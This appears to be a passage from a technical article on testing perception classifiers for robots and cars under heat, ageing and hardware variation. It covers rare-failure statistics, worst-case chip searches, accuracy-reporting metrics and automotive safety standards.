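In *Thermal-Headroom Routing for Efficient Robot Perception in Extreme Heat*, Roy, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied object detection on a simulated chip that starts throttling at 90 °C. They compared the largest and smallest of four detector settings with two programs that switch between settings. The table shows results from two-minute runs in 55 °C air.

| Choice of detector | Missed deadlines | Longest run of misses | Agreement with largest detector |
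|---|---|---|---|
| Always the largest | 88% | 91 s | 1.000 |
| Always the smallest | 0% | 0 s | 0.695 |
| Switch after delays appear | 32% | 0.9 s | 0.929 |
| Switch before the chip overheats | 25% | 0.8 s | 0.883 |

A test that didn't enforce the deadline would rank the largest detector first, although that detector almost never met it. The deadline was strict, and even on a cool chip the largest detector missed it about half the time. Roy and colleagues also chose harsh heating conditions. They cite a test in which a real Orin in an enclosure at 40 °C ran a lighter detector without throttling.

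A car's version of the same chip may behave differently. According to NVIDIA's *Thermal Management*, the safety versions of its operating system for cars do not support hardware-based throttling. NVIDIA's *Thermal Shutdown* explains that, by default, a chip that exceeds its temperature limit only notifies a separate safety manager and does not shut itself down. The example limits in NVIDIA's *Configuring Thermal Shutdown* are 125 °C for Orin and 115 °C for its successor, Thor. Engineers therefore need to test the actual computer at high temperature, with the car's own software and settings, and include the safety manager's response.

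### Crashes and invalid results

Changes in clock speed can also expose faults in the software that runs a trained network. Zou, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *GPU Temperature Simulation-Based Testing for In-Vehicle Deep Learning Frameworks*, tested two such programs, PaddleInference and TensorRT, which the self-driving systems Apollo and Autoware use. They did not heat a processor. They calculated its temperature T after t seconds and set the clock of a desktop graphics card to match:

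T = T_end + (T_start − T_end) × e^(−0.015 t)

clock above 40 °C = normal clock × [1 − 0.15 × (T − 40) / 50]

clock below 40 °C = normal clock × [1 + 0.05 × (40 − T) / 80]

In one scenario, a processor starts heavy work at −40 °C and warms towards 90 °C. It reaches about 37 °C after a minute. Its clock speed falls from 105% of normal at the start to 85% at 90 °C.

Zou and colleagues took networks from the two driving systems and inserted operations that they expected to be sensitive to clock changes. These were large matrix calculations, calculations at high or mixed precision, and operations that process a sequence in strict order. They compared the results with those of the software used to develop the networks. In 24 hours they found 18 crashes, 3 cases of invalid numbers and 15 large differences in output. Developers have confirmed 15 of the crashes and invalid-number faults. Zou and colleagues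 attributed 11 faults to temperature:

| Cause, according to Zou and colleagues | Faults | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Slow execution | 2 | a calculation exceeded its time limit, or the processor stopped responding |
| Irregular clock signal | 3 | parts of the calculation lost synchronisation and the program failed |
| Unfinished arithmetic | 3 | the output contained invalid numbers |
| Fragmented memory | 3 | the program ran out of memory |

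The first row shows that a late answer can turn into a crash if the software stops waiting for it.

Zou and colleagues' explanation that a slower clock leaves too little time for carries to finish is doubtful. A slower clock gives carries more time, and Sarmadi and colleagues use one to prevent this error. The number of faults due to temperature is also uncertain. Without the simulated temperature changes, the same method found only 2 crashes in 24 hours, yet 10 of the original 18 were supposedly unrelated to temperature. Either some of those 10 did depend on the clock, or the number of faults found varies greatly from run to run.

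The method is useful for finding software faults, but Zou and colleagues did not measure how often the networks gave wrong labels. A simulated temperature also cannot reveal errors in worn transistors. To find those errors, engineers have to run the classifier on an aged device, at both ends of its temperature range and at its lowest permitted voltage.

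## Estimating rare failures and searching for the worst device

Engineers who can produce images or devices for any hardware condition can either estimate how often a classifier will fail across the conditions it is likely to meet, or find out how badly it can fail under any condition the specification allows. Only the failure rate depends on how common each condition is, so a classifier can have a very low failure rate across a fleet of cars and still be useless on one device that meets the specification.

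### How many tests a failure rate needs

Suppose that a classifier fails with probability p and engineers test it on n independent images. The share of failures they observe varies by chance, with a relative standard error of

relative error = √[(1 − p) / (n × p)]

For a small failure rate p, the relative standard error of the estimate is about one divided by the square root of the expected number of failures. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures, which takes about a million images at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. With that many images, the estimate has only about a two-in-three chance of being within 10% of the true rate. Raising that chance to 95% takes 3.8 million images.

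Showing that the failure rate is below some limit takes fewer tests than estimating the rate itself. If n tests produce no failures, engineers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing no failures is only 5%. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Koopman and Wagner apply it to driving in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*: a test fleet has to drive at least about three times the target distance between crashes without a crash.

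| Failure rate | Tests to measure it to within 10% (one standard error) | Failure-free tests to show that the rate is lower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,900 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 million | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100 million | 3 million |

The failure-free test needs relatively few images, but it often rejects classifiers that meet the limit. If the limit is 1 failure in 10,000 images and a classifier fails at half that rate, it has only a 22% chance of passing a 30,000-image test. A failure-free result also means little when the sample is small. For example, Yu and Li found no false positives at the last stage in their small set of hot images, but at most nine negatives reached that stage, so the result is compatible with a false-positive rate there of up to 28%.

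Both calculations assume independent tests, which is hard to achieve with hardware. Suppose engineers take 100 images with each of 10,000 sensors. Some sensors are worse than others, so failures cluster. If the correlation between failures on the same sensor is 0.1, the million images give only as much information as 92,000 independent ones, and the relative error in estimating a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 rises from 10% to 33%. Adding sensors would help much more than taking more images with each.

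### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Random testing spends nearly all its effort on images that the classifier gets right. *Subset sampling* concentrates on difficult ones. It treats a rare failure as the last of several nested events F₁, F₂ and so on, each fairly common among the cases that reached the one before:

P(failure) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₂) × …

A failure rate of 10⁻⁴ then becomes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1.

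To apply this, engineers need a measure of how close the classifier came to misclassifying each image, such as the margin by which the correct class outscored the highest-scoring wrong one. They test 1,000 random images and keep the 100 with the smallest margins. From these they move step by step to similar images, accepting only those at least as difficult as the easiest of the 100, until they have 1,000 again. The hardest 100 of the new set represent the hardest 1% of all images. Another round reaches the hardest 0.1%. If a tenth of the images at that level are misclassified, the failure rate is 10⁻⁴.

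If all the images at each level were independent, reaching an error of 10% would take 3,600 images per level, or 14,400 in total. That is about 70 times fewer than random testing needs. The actual saving is smaller, because moving to a similar image gives less new information than drawing a fresh one.

Structural engineers introduced the method as subset simulation, building on an older technique for rare events, according to *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016). It needs only a system's inputs and outputs, as *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation* (2011) notes, so it can test a cascade or a neural network without knowledge of how either works. *SAFARI* (2022) uses it on neural image models to estimate how often small changes to a picture make the explanation of the model's decision misleading. Chip designers use it to estimate the probability of rare circuit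 failures. Tao, Sun and colleagues (2019) found it significantly more accurate than traditional methods for circuits with more than a few hundred varying parameters.

Shi, Alawieh and colleagues (2016), in *Efficient statistical validation of machine learning systems for autonomous driving*, brought subset sampling from circuits to driving. An engineer can change a transistor's threshold voltage by a small amount, but there is no obvious small step from one recorded road scene to another. They therefore arranged the test images in a graph, so that the search could move from one image to its neighbours. If the search moved to unrelated images instead, only one move in 1,000 would succeed at the level of the hardest 0.1%, and subset sampling would be no better than random testing.

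Their method ran 15.2 times as fast as random testing. Yu and colleagues report the same figure in their 2019 chapter, which combines the method with simulated images from hot and aged cameras, so the two publications probably report one result. The system under test was very probably a cascade detector for traffic signs. Such a detector suits subset sampling because the image blocks that pass each stage already form nested subsets, so the speed-up for a neural classifier could be quite different.

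The method can miss sudden failures. If heat gradually reduces the classifier's margin, the hardest images at each level guide the search towards failures. But a worn digital chip can lose accuracy suddenly, leaving no intermediate level to guide the search. The search can also concentrate on one kind of failure, such as noise at night, and miss another, such as glare.

### Making failures more common

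In *importance sampling*, engineers deliberately test too many difficult cases and then correct for it. If condition x has probability p(x) on the road and q(x) in the test, each failure counts with the weight p(x)/q(x):

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × sum of p(x)/q(x) over the failures

Suppose 1 in 1,000 road images comes from a sensor above 95 °C, and the classifier gets 5% of these wrong but makes no other mistakes. The failure rate is 5 × 10⁻⁵, and random testing needs 2 million images to measure it to within 10%. If half of the test images come from sensors above 95 °C, each failure counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a failure, and 3,900 images are enough for the same precision.

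The correction is accurate only if the probabilities used in it are accurate. If it assumes that 1 in 1,000 road images is hot but the true rate is 1 in 500, the estimate will be half the true value however many images engineers test. Sampling methods also can't determine how often heat and high gain coincide in real cars.

In *Certifiable Evaluation for Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems using Deep Importance Sampling*, Arief, Cen and colleagues tested the idea on MicronNet, a neural traffic-sign classifier that is 98.7% accurate on the German sign collection. They added random noise to signs that it normally classified correctly. They then trained a simpler network on 40,000 examples to predict which noise would make MicronNet fail. They used this network to find the most probable failures and drew new test images from around them.

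| Standard deviation of the noise | Failure rate | Images for random testing | Images for importance sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 8.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 90,239 | 44,204 | 2.0 times |
| 0.2 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 18,181,798 | 418,983 | 43.4 times |

The image counts are for a relative error of 10%. Importance sampling needed about one-fortieth as many images as random testing for the rarer failures, but half as many for the more common ones. Its estimates were close to those from random testing, 2% higher for the rarer failures and 9% lower for the more common ones. A related method that gives an upper limit needed even fewer images, but its limits were 10 and 14 times the actual rates.

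The larger saving may be understated. By the formula above, measuring a rate of 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to within 10% takes 50 million random images, not 18 million, which would make the saving about 120-fold. However, the search for dangerous points took 72 hours, while a graphics processor that classifies 10,000 of these small images a second would finish all 50 million in under an hour and a half. Importance sampling is worthwhile when each test is slow, such as a detailed circuit simulation or a drive in a simulator.

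Arief and colleagues also stopped the search after 100 dangerous points, although they expected far more to exist. The test will rarely sample any region of failures that those points don't cover, so the estimate can be too low without any sign of a problem. The noise was also severe, because if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a standard deviation of 0.2 is 51 brightness levels out of 255, more than ten times the noise of the example pixel at 95 °C at night.

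### Searching for the worst chip

An engineer looking for the worst case needs only the limits of the variation and a way to search within them, not probabilities. Researchers have done this mainly for *compute-in-memory* chips, which store each of a network's weights as the electrical conductance of memory cells and do the calculation in the same place. This saves energy, but a cell never holds exactly the intended value. Manufacturers therefore use write-verify, in which they write a value, read it back and correct it until it is close enough.

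With write-verify, the average loss of accuracy can be below 0.5%. Yan, Hu and Shi (2022), in *Computing-In-Memory Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems*, asked how much worse a permitted chip could be. In their simulation, write-verify kept every weight within 0.03 of its intended value. They searched for the combination of errors that left the fewest test images correctly classified:

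minimise (number of correct labels), with every weight error between −0.03 and +0.03

The number of correct labels changes in jumps, so a computer cannot use it to calculate which way to adjust the weights. Yan and colleagues replaced this count with a smooth measure based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. This let them use the gradient method that trains networks to adjust the weight errors so that the network performed worse. For comparison, they simulated 100,000 chips with random errors.

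| Neural classifier and images | Accuracy without errors | Worst of 100,000 random chips | Searched chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 99.12% | 97.34% | 7.35% |
| ConvNet, CIFAR-10 | 85.31% | 60.12% | 4.27% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 95.14% | 88.77% | 0.00% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.75% | 43.98% | 0.00% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 71.59% | 66.43% | 0.06% |

Random guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. In the worst case the search found, ResNet-18 got every picture wrong. The search took 20 minutes, compared with 90 hours for the random chips.

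A car could not use the classifier's confidence to detect such a chip. The searched LeNet was on average 90% confident in its wrong answers and 47% confident in its right ones. But it labelled most images as the same digit, which a simple check would detect. Yan and colleagues suggest testing the accuracy of every chip instead of a random sample. Twenty labelled images per chip would be enough to detect a failure this severe.

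### Training against the worst case

Manufacturers can tighten write-verify, but that makes programming slower. To keep the worst-case loss within 5%, Yan and colleagues had to reduce the limit from 0.03 to 0.005 for ResNet-18 and 0.003 for ConvNet. They also tried *adversarial training*, which searches for the most harmful weight errors at each training step and trains the network to cope with them. At the usual limit of 0.03, this raised worst-case accuracy from 7% to 98% for LeNet and from 4% to 67% for ConvNet, but only from 0% to 35% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

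*Compute-in-Memory based Neural Network Accelerators for Safety-Critical Systems* (Yan, Hu and Shi, 2023) introduces A-TRICE, a method that combines adversarial training with random noise from a bell curve cut off on one side. It raised worst-case accuracy over ordinary noise training by up to 33 percentage points for ConvNet and 31 for ResNet-18. The table shows ConvNet's worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10 at several levels of device variation.

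| Device variation | Ordinary training | Cut-off noise only | A-TRICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.9% | 84.5% | 84.2% |
| 0.1 | 12.2% | 34.2% | 56.1% |
| 0.2 | 3.3% | 8.9% | 16.1% |
| 0.3 | 1.5% | 4.3% | 10.1% |

The method lowers accuracy on a perfect chip by less than 2 points. However, 56% is still far too low for a car, and at higher variation the network is hardly better than guessing. Yan and colleagues did not compare A-TRICE with adversarial training alone, so it is unclear how much the added noise contributes. Other researchers still train for average performance. *Special Session* (2025), for example, reports that a newer training method improves it by up to 46.71%, but this is weak evidence of how the worst chip performs.

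### A search with 32 adjustable properties

Roy, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Search Shows That Random-Device Testing Underestimates Worst-Case Error*, searched a much smaller space. They simulated a processor that performs part of a neural network's calculations with light. The networks solved physical problems, such as predicting the pressure in a heat exchanger, rather than classifying images. Each device had 32 properties that could vary within set tolerances, including the alignment and focus of its optical parts. Roy and colleagues compared the error of the device found by the search with that of the worst random device.

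| Random devices tested | Networks | Searched error, as a multiple of the worst random error |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 1.08 to 3.10 |
| 1,000 | 120 | 1.06 to 2.71 |
| 16,256 (as many tests as the search used) | 24 | 1.21 to 2.26 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 1.45 to 2.12 |

Even very large random samples did not find errors as high as those found by searching for the worst device. Average error also understated the effect of wider tolerances. When Roy and colleagues widened all the tolerances eightfold, the average error of random devices rose by at most 75%, while the error found by search rose 2.6-fold to 8.1-fold.

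The worst device often had at least one property short of its limit. Several of the devices found by the search combined extreme values of two properties with almost perfect alignment, perhaps because the networks had adapted to the imperfections in their training. Random corners, which are devices with every property at one end of its range, came within 10% of the error found by the search for only 8 of 24 networks. Testing only corners can therefore miss the worst case, especially for a network trained on varied hardware.

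Training on a mixture of random devices and devices found by the search reduced the worst error by 13 to 44% on average, depending on the task, compared with further training on random devices alone. Training on the mixture was the best of six methods in all 20 comparisons.

A search can find a bad device, but it can't prove that no worse one exists. Roy and colleagues tried to calculate a guaranteed upper limit on the error. The limit was useful when they shrank the tolerances to 0.5% of their normal width, but at full width it was about 600 million times the highest error they had found.

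### Whether the worst device will ever exist

One objection to searching for the worst device is that nobody will ever manufacture it, which is almost certainly true for compute-in-memory chips with independent errors. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights. If the damage required only 1,000 of them to err in particular directions, the chance would be 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰¹. *When Small Variations Become Big Failures* (Qin, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a summary by the same research group, concedes that such extreme cases "may be exceedingly rare" and are hard to use as an engineering target.

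They propose a percentile instead, such as the accuracy that only the worst 1% of chips fall below. Random testing can estimate this with relatively few chips. The worst of 299 random chips lies in the worst 1% with 95% confidence, and nuclear engineers use the same reasoning when they run 59 random simulations to cover the worst 5%. But a manufacturer of a million cars would still have 10,000 chips below the 1% mark, and the percentile does not show how inaccurate those chips are.

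A random sample can easily miss rare but dangerous devices. If 1 chip in 100,000 is dangerous, a fleet of a million cars contains about ten of them, but a sample of 1,000 chips has only a 1% chance of including one. In Roy and colleagues' heat-exchanger test, for 11 of the networks, none of 1,000 random devices had an error above 1% in average pressure, but the devices found by searching did. They also argue that a finished device's properties are fixed but unknown, not random, so a promised accuracy has to hold for every device within the specification.

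The credibility of a worst-case device found by search depends largely on whether its errors could have a common cause. Yan and colleagues treat every memory cell as independent, although they note that manufacturing defects can affect neighbouring cells or a whole chip together. Heat could likewise shift millions of cells in the same direction. Random testing with independent errors would never produce such a chip, and a search that adjusts each weight separately would produce a much less plausible one. Searching over the shared causes, such as temperature, supply voltage and position on the silicon wafer, would be better.

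The number of separate causes also determines how much a search can add. Roy and colleagues give a rule of thumb for D properties that contribute equally and independently to the error, and N random devices:

worst possible excess error / worst excess in the sample ≈ √[3D / (2 ln N)]

The ratio is 2.6 for 32 properties and 1,000 devices, and about 1,200 for ResNet-18's 11 million weights and 100,000 chips. The approximation breaks down when there are very few properties, but a direct calculation for four properties and 1,000 devices gives a worst random excess of about 80% of the maximum. The earlier four-factor camera test therefore hardly needs a sophisticated search. Engineers can test every combination and then add finer steps around the worst one.

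## Reporting failures against nominal accuracy

Every test method described so far produces a record of which images the classifier got right under nominal conditions and which it got right at a corner. The same failures can look trivial or alarming depending on how engineers summarise this record.

### One test, several figures

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 images, first under nominal conditions and then as a hot camera would record them.

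| | Right at the corner | Wrong at the corner | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right under nominal conditions | 9,420 | 380 | 9,800 |
| Wrong under nominal conditions | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |

Four figures describe the change:

accuracy drop = nominal accuracy − corner accuracy = 98% − 95% = 3 percentage points

relative accuracy = corner accuracy / nominal accuracy = 95 / 98 = 96.9%

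error ratio = corner error rate / nominal error rate = 5 / 2 = 2.5

new-failure rate = newly wrong images / images right under nominal conditions = 380 / 9,800 = 3.9%

A supplier could truthfully report that the classifier keeps 97% of its accuracy in the heat, even though it makes two and a half times as many mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses relative accuracy to compare image classifiers. For a car, the error ratio is often more informative because errors cause the harm, but it is unstable when nominal errors are rare. For example, a rise from 1 to 5 errors in 10,000 images is a fivefold increase, although accuracy falls by only 0.04 percentage points.

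The accuracy drop shows only the net change. Accuracy would also fall by 3 points if 300 images newly failed and none improved, or if 500 newly failed and 200 improved. The new-failure rate would be 3.1% in the first case and 5.1% in the second, where the classifier responds much less predictably to heat. Developers use a similar measure when they replace one version of a classifier with another. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines it as the negative flip rate, the number of new failures divided by the total number of images. In the example, the negative flip rate is 3.8% and the new-failure rate is 3.9%, but for a classifier with 50% nominal accuracy the negative flip rate would be half the new-failure rate.

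Some new failures would occur even if the hardware did not change, because random noise differs between two pictures of the same scene. Engineers can measure this by running the nominal test twice with fresh noise. If 60 images go from right to wrong between the two nominal runs, noise alone could account for about 60 of the 380 new failures at the corner.

The choice of nominal condition also matters when the chip changes with age. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for programs that count people in crowds, runs each program at three levels of numerical precision and compares its errors on degraded and clean images at the same precision, which isolates the effect of the images. Suppose a new car's classifier has an error rate of 2% on nominal images. As the car ages, its chip uses shorter numbers to avoid timing errors, and the error rate rises to 4% on nominal images and 8% on images from a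 hot camera. The 8% rate is twice the old car's nominal rate and four times the new car's. A report should give both ratios.

### Comparing classifiers

Some corners are harder than others for any classifier. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, the paper that introduced the Common Corruptions, adjust for this by dividing a classifier's errors by those of a baseline, the older network AlexNet:

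corruption error = classifier's errors, summed over five severities / AlexNet's errors, summed over the same severities

The mean corruption error averages the ratio of a classifier's error rate to a baseline's over 15 types of corruption. A relative version first subtracts each network's error rate on clean images from its error rate on corrupted ones, so it compares how much accuracy each network loses. Suppose the classifier gets 2% of the example images wrong under nominal conditions and 5% at the hot corner, while the baseline gets 10% and 20% wrong. The classifier's corruption error at that corner is 5 / 20 = 25%, and its relative corruption error is (5 − 2) / (20 − 10) = 30%.

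| Network | Error on clean images | Mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100% |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 93.5% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 are almost equally accurate on clean images, but ResNet-18 is clearly more accurate on corrupted ones. ResNet-50 makes 55% as many errors as AlexNet on clean images and about 77% as many on corrupted ones, so its advantage is smaller on corrupted images. By the relative measure, Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no progress in robustness from AlexNet to the ResNets. The newer networks did better on corrupted images mainly because they were better on all images.

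A corruption error can be interpreted only with its baseline. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, uses a different baseline for each of its two sets of questions. It uses mean corruption error only to rank models, and measures deployment risk by a model's worst loss of accuracy and how often severe failures occur.

A small loss of accuracy does not make a classifier the safer choice either. A classifier that falls from 94% to 93.5% at a corner loses much less than the example classifier, but it still makes more errors there. In a related study of programs that predict quantities such as air pollution and wind turbine output, *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting*, Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) found that the ranking by nominal error could differ from the ranking by error under the worst simulated sensor fault. They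 therefore report each program's nominal error, its error under the worst fault and its relative loss.

### Averages and the worst corner

With several corners, engineers can report the lowest accuracy or an average weighted by how often each condition occurs:

worst-corner accuracy = lowest accuracy at any corner tested

weighted accuracy = sum over conditions of (share of driving time × accuracy)

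The table places the example in a wider test, with invented shares of driving time.

| Condition | Share of driving time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 90% | 98.0% |
| Cold | 6% | 97.8% |
| Hot, by day | 3.5% | 97.0% |
| Hot, at night | 0.5% | 95.0% |

The weighted accuracy is 97.9%, and the worst-corner accuracy is 95.0%. If accuracy on hot nights fell to 60%, the weighted accuracy would still be 97.8%. The weighted figure is suitable for estimating errors across a fleet, but it barely changes when accuracy collapses in this one condition. Hendrycks and Dietterich also define robustness as an average weighted by real-world frequency, although their benchmark gives all 15 corruptions equal weight.

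Measured worst-corner accuracy depends on how many corners engineers test and how many images they use at each. Suppose the true accuracy is 95% in all 81 combinations of the earlier four-factor design, and each combination is tested on its own 1,000 images. By chance alone, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 93%. Engineers can remove this bias by testing the worst corner again on new images.

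### Whether the difference is real

The nominal and corner tests use the same scenes, so engineers should compare the results image by image. McNemar's test does this by using only the images whose result changed:

χ² = (newly wrong − newly right)² / (newly wrong + newly right) = (380 − 80)² / (380 + 80) = 196

If the corner had no effect on accuracy, images would go from correct to wrong about as often as from wrong to correct, and χ² would exceed 3.84 in 5% of tests. A value of 196 practically rules out chance. With 100 images, the same 3-point drop might come from 4 new failures and 1 improvement. Engineers should use the exact version of the test for so few changes. In this case it gives a 37.5% probability that chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven.

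A confidence interval is more useful than the test, because it gives the plausible size of the drop:

standard error = √[newly wrong + newly right − (newly wrong − newly right)² / n] / n

For n = 10,000 this is √451 / 10,000, or 0.21 points, so the 95% interval runs from 2.6 to 3.4 points. Treating the two tests as using unrelated images would widen the interval to 2.5–3.5 points.

Both calculations assume that the images are independent, but frames from a moving car are not. Suppose the 10,000 images show 500 stretches of road, with 20 frames of each, and the classifier's result always changes on all 20 frames together. Then 19 stretches newly fail and 4 improve. The drop is still significant, with a χ² of 9.8, but the interval widens to between 1.1 and 4.9 points. Engineers should therefore count or resample whole drives, and whole cameras if they use several.

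Testing many corners also produces false alarms. At the usual 5% level, 81 comparisons would give about four significant differences even if no corner had any effect. A simple and rather strict correction is to divide the 5% by the number of comparisons.

### Misses, false positives and classes

Suppose the example classifier only decides whether a picture contains a stop sign, and 2,000 of the 10,000 pictures do. Two very different outcomes have the same accuracy of 95%:

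| | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 100 of 8,000 (1.25%) |
| Corner, outcome A | 400 of 2,000 (20%) | 100 of 8,000 (1.25%) |
| Corner, outcome B | 100 of 2,000 (5%) | 400 of 8,000 (5%) |

In outcome A the classifier misses one stop sign in five, and the car may drive into a junction without stopping. In outcome B the car may brake for no reason and be hit from behind. The two outcomes need different remedies. Engineers also have to keep the classifier's decision threshold fixed between the tests, which Yu and Li did not do in their heat experiment. Otherwise the comparison may hide an increase in misses.

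A classifier that names many kinds of sign needs separate results for each kind. Suppose the 10,000 images show 40 kinds, with 250 images of each, and the classifier gets 5 of each kind wrong under nominal conditions. If all 300 extra errors at the corner fall on two kinds, overall accuracy drops only from 98% to 95%, but accuracy on those two drops to 38% while the rest stay at 98%. Separate results need enough images of each kind, since by the rule of three, 50 images without a failure only show that the failure rate is below about 6%.

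The seriousness of an error also depends on which wrong label the classifier assigns. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues at the car supplier Bosch, 2023) points out that confusing one sign that requires a stop with another does not lead to dangerous behaviour. It adds that standard training gives every image equal weight, whereas a rare but severe event can matter as much to safety as a frequent mild one. A table of true labels against assigned labels for each corner lets readers apply their own weights.

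### Confidence scores at a corner

A car can use a neural classifier's confidence scores to decide when to slow down or rely on another sensor. This works only if the scores match the actual accuracy, so that about 90% of the labels with 90% confidence are right. The usual measure of the mismatch sorts the answers into groups by confidence:

expected calibration error = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

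Suppose the example classifier has the same confidence scores in both tests:

| Confidence | Answers | Right under nominal conditions | Right at the corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,000 | 8,910 (99%) | 8,800 (97.8%) |
| 89% | 1,000 | 890 (89%) | 700 (70%) |

The calibration error rises from zero to only 3 points on average, but 30% of the answers in the less confident group are now wrong. A car set to accept every answer with at least 85% confidence would accept all of these wrong answers.

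In *Optical aberrations in autonomous driving*, Wolf, Braun and Ulrich (2024) studied this problem with windscreen distortion, using a neural network that labels every pixel of a road scene. They describe how this kind of shift in the images makes networks increasingly overconfident. A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw scores by a number T, unrelated to physical temperature, before converting them to probabilities. With two classes and a score difference of 2.2, the confidence is 90% at T = 1 and 75% at T = 2, while the label stays the same. Wolf and colleagues used a second network to choose T for each image from the raw scores and an estimate of the optical distortion. This significantly lowered the calibration error.

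Wolf and colleagues tested recalibration only for optical distortion, but engineers could try it for heat by supplying the sensor's temperature and gain as inputs. Recalibration makes the classifier's confidence scores more accurate but does not correct any labels, so a report should give accuracy and calibration error separately for each combination of extreme conditions tested.

### What the standards cover

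Safety standards for cars distinguish between a system that is faulty and one that works as designed but not well enough. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. FAME's *Fault* (2025), an entry in an EU-funded glossary, uses this standard's definition of a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure. Engineers rate each hazard by how often people are exposed to it, how well a driver could control it and how severe the harm could be. Borg, Englund and colleagues (2019) explain in *Safely Entering the Deep* that this rating determines how rigorous development and testing must be. Swedish automotive experts at their workshops confirmed that the standard fits neural networks poorly. For example, it relies on people reviewing source code, but a trained network's behaviour depends on its weights.

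Both the current edition of ISO 26262 and the next exclude the nominal performance of electronic systems, so a classifier's ordinary accuracy is outside their scope. The current, second edition includes ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018). A 12-week ballot on a draft of the next edition of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8* opened on 14 October 2026.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (first edition, 2022; due for revision), fills this gap by covering hazards that arise without a fault, because the specification or the performance is insufficient. ISO lists a lack of robustness to "sensor input variations" among the causes, and notes that such causes are particularly relevant to machine learning. A *triggering condition* is a circumstance that exposes the weakness. For example, on a warm night (the triggering condition),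 noise from a hot camera could cause a classifier that tolerates little noise (the insufficiency) to miss a stop sign, so that the car does not stop.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), extends both standards to AI. It covers insufficient outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors in a car's AI components. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and has abandoned two proposed successor parts.

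The image-quality standard IEEE 2020-2024, published in March 2025, gives standard methods for measuring noise, colour, dynamic range, flare and other properties of automotive cameras (IEEE, 2025). It does not cover classifiers. According to the IEEE Standards Association's *P2020* page, it is meant to give the industry common methods and reference points. Engineers can use these methods to describe a hot camera's pictures in terms that another laboratory can check.

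### Where a hot but working camera belongs

Under these definitions, the same temperature can fall under different standards, depending on whether the hardware still meets its specification.

| Condition | Fault? | Relevant standards |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor at 95 °C, noise within specification | no | ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Sensor at 95 °C, noise above specification | yes | ISO 26262 |
| Old sensor with the expected number of hot pixels | no | ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 |
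| White balance misjudges an unusual scene | no | ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 |
| Worn processor miscalculates | yes | ISO 26262, ISO/PAS 8800 |

The boundary therefore depends partly on what the manufacturer specifies. If the specification allows a certain noise level only up to 85 °C, a sensor with that much noise at 95 °C is outside its permitted conditions, and the car has to detect or prevent this. If the specification allows the same noise up to 105 °C, the sensor is working normally and the classifier has to work despite the noise. Both cases require testing at 95 °C.

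ISO and IEEE do not mention a permitted drop in accuracy in the published scope of any of these documents. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to set an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per X kilometres, with X left open. In the introduction to ISO/PAS 8800, ISO explains that AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for detailed requirements to guarantee an acceptably low risk. Manufacturers have to argue for each project that the risk is acceptably low.

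A manufacturer can derive a limit for each corner from its overall target. Suppose it accepts one missed stop sign in 100,000 across all driving, and nominal driving uses half the allowance, leaving the other half for hot nights. If hot nights make up 0.5% of driving, the limit on those nights is about 1 missed sign in 1,000. If they make up 5%, as they might for a robotaxi in a hot city, the limit is about 1 in 10,000. A single permitted accuracy drop for all cars would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. However, an average target allows a high risk in rare conditions, so manufacturers should also set a minimum accuracy for the worst corner.

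### What a report has to state

For others to check or repeat a test, a report needs to include:

- the type and version of the classifier, its decision threshold, the ISP settings, and whether its training included images from the tested corners;
- the nominal condition and every corner in physical units, including sensor temperature, age, exposure time, gain and white-balance error;
- how the engineers produced the images, with the sensor model and its measured dark-current curve for simulated images, or the full photographic set-up for real ones, since print size and distance alone can change accuracy greatly;
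- the number of images for each class, where they came from, and how many separate scenes and cameras they represent;
- the four counts of images right or wrong under nominal conditions and at the corner, for every class and every corner tested, not only the worst;
- misses, false positives and calibration error at each corner, with late and missing answers counted as failures if the test includes the processor;
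- confidence intervals, the method for handling related images, and the source of any weights for how often conditions occur.
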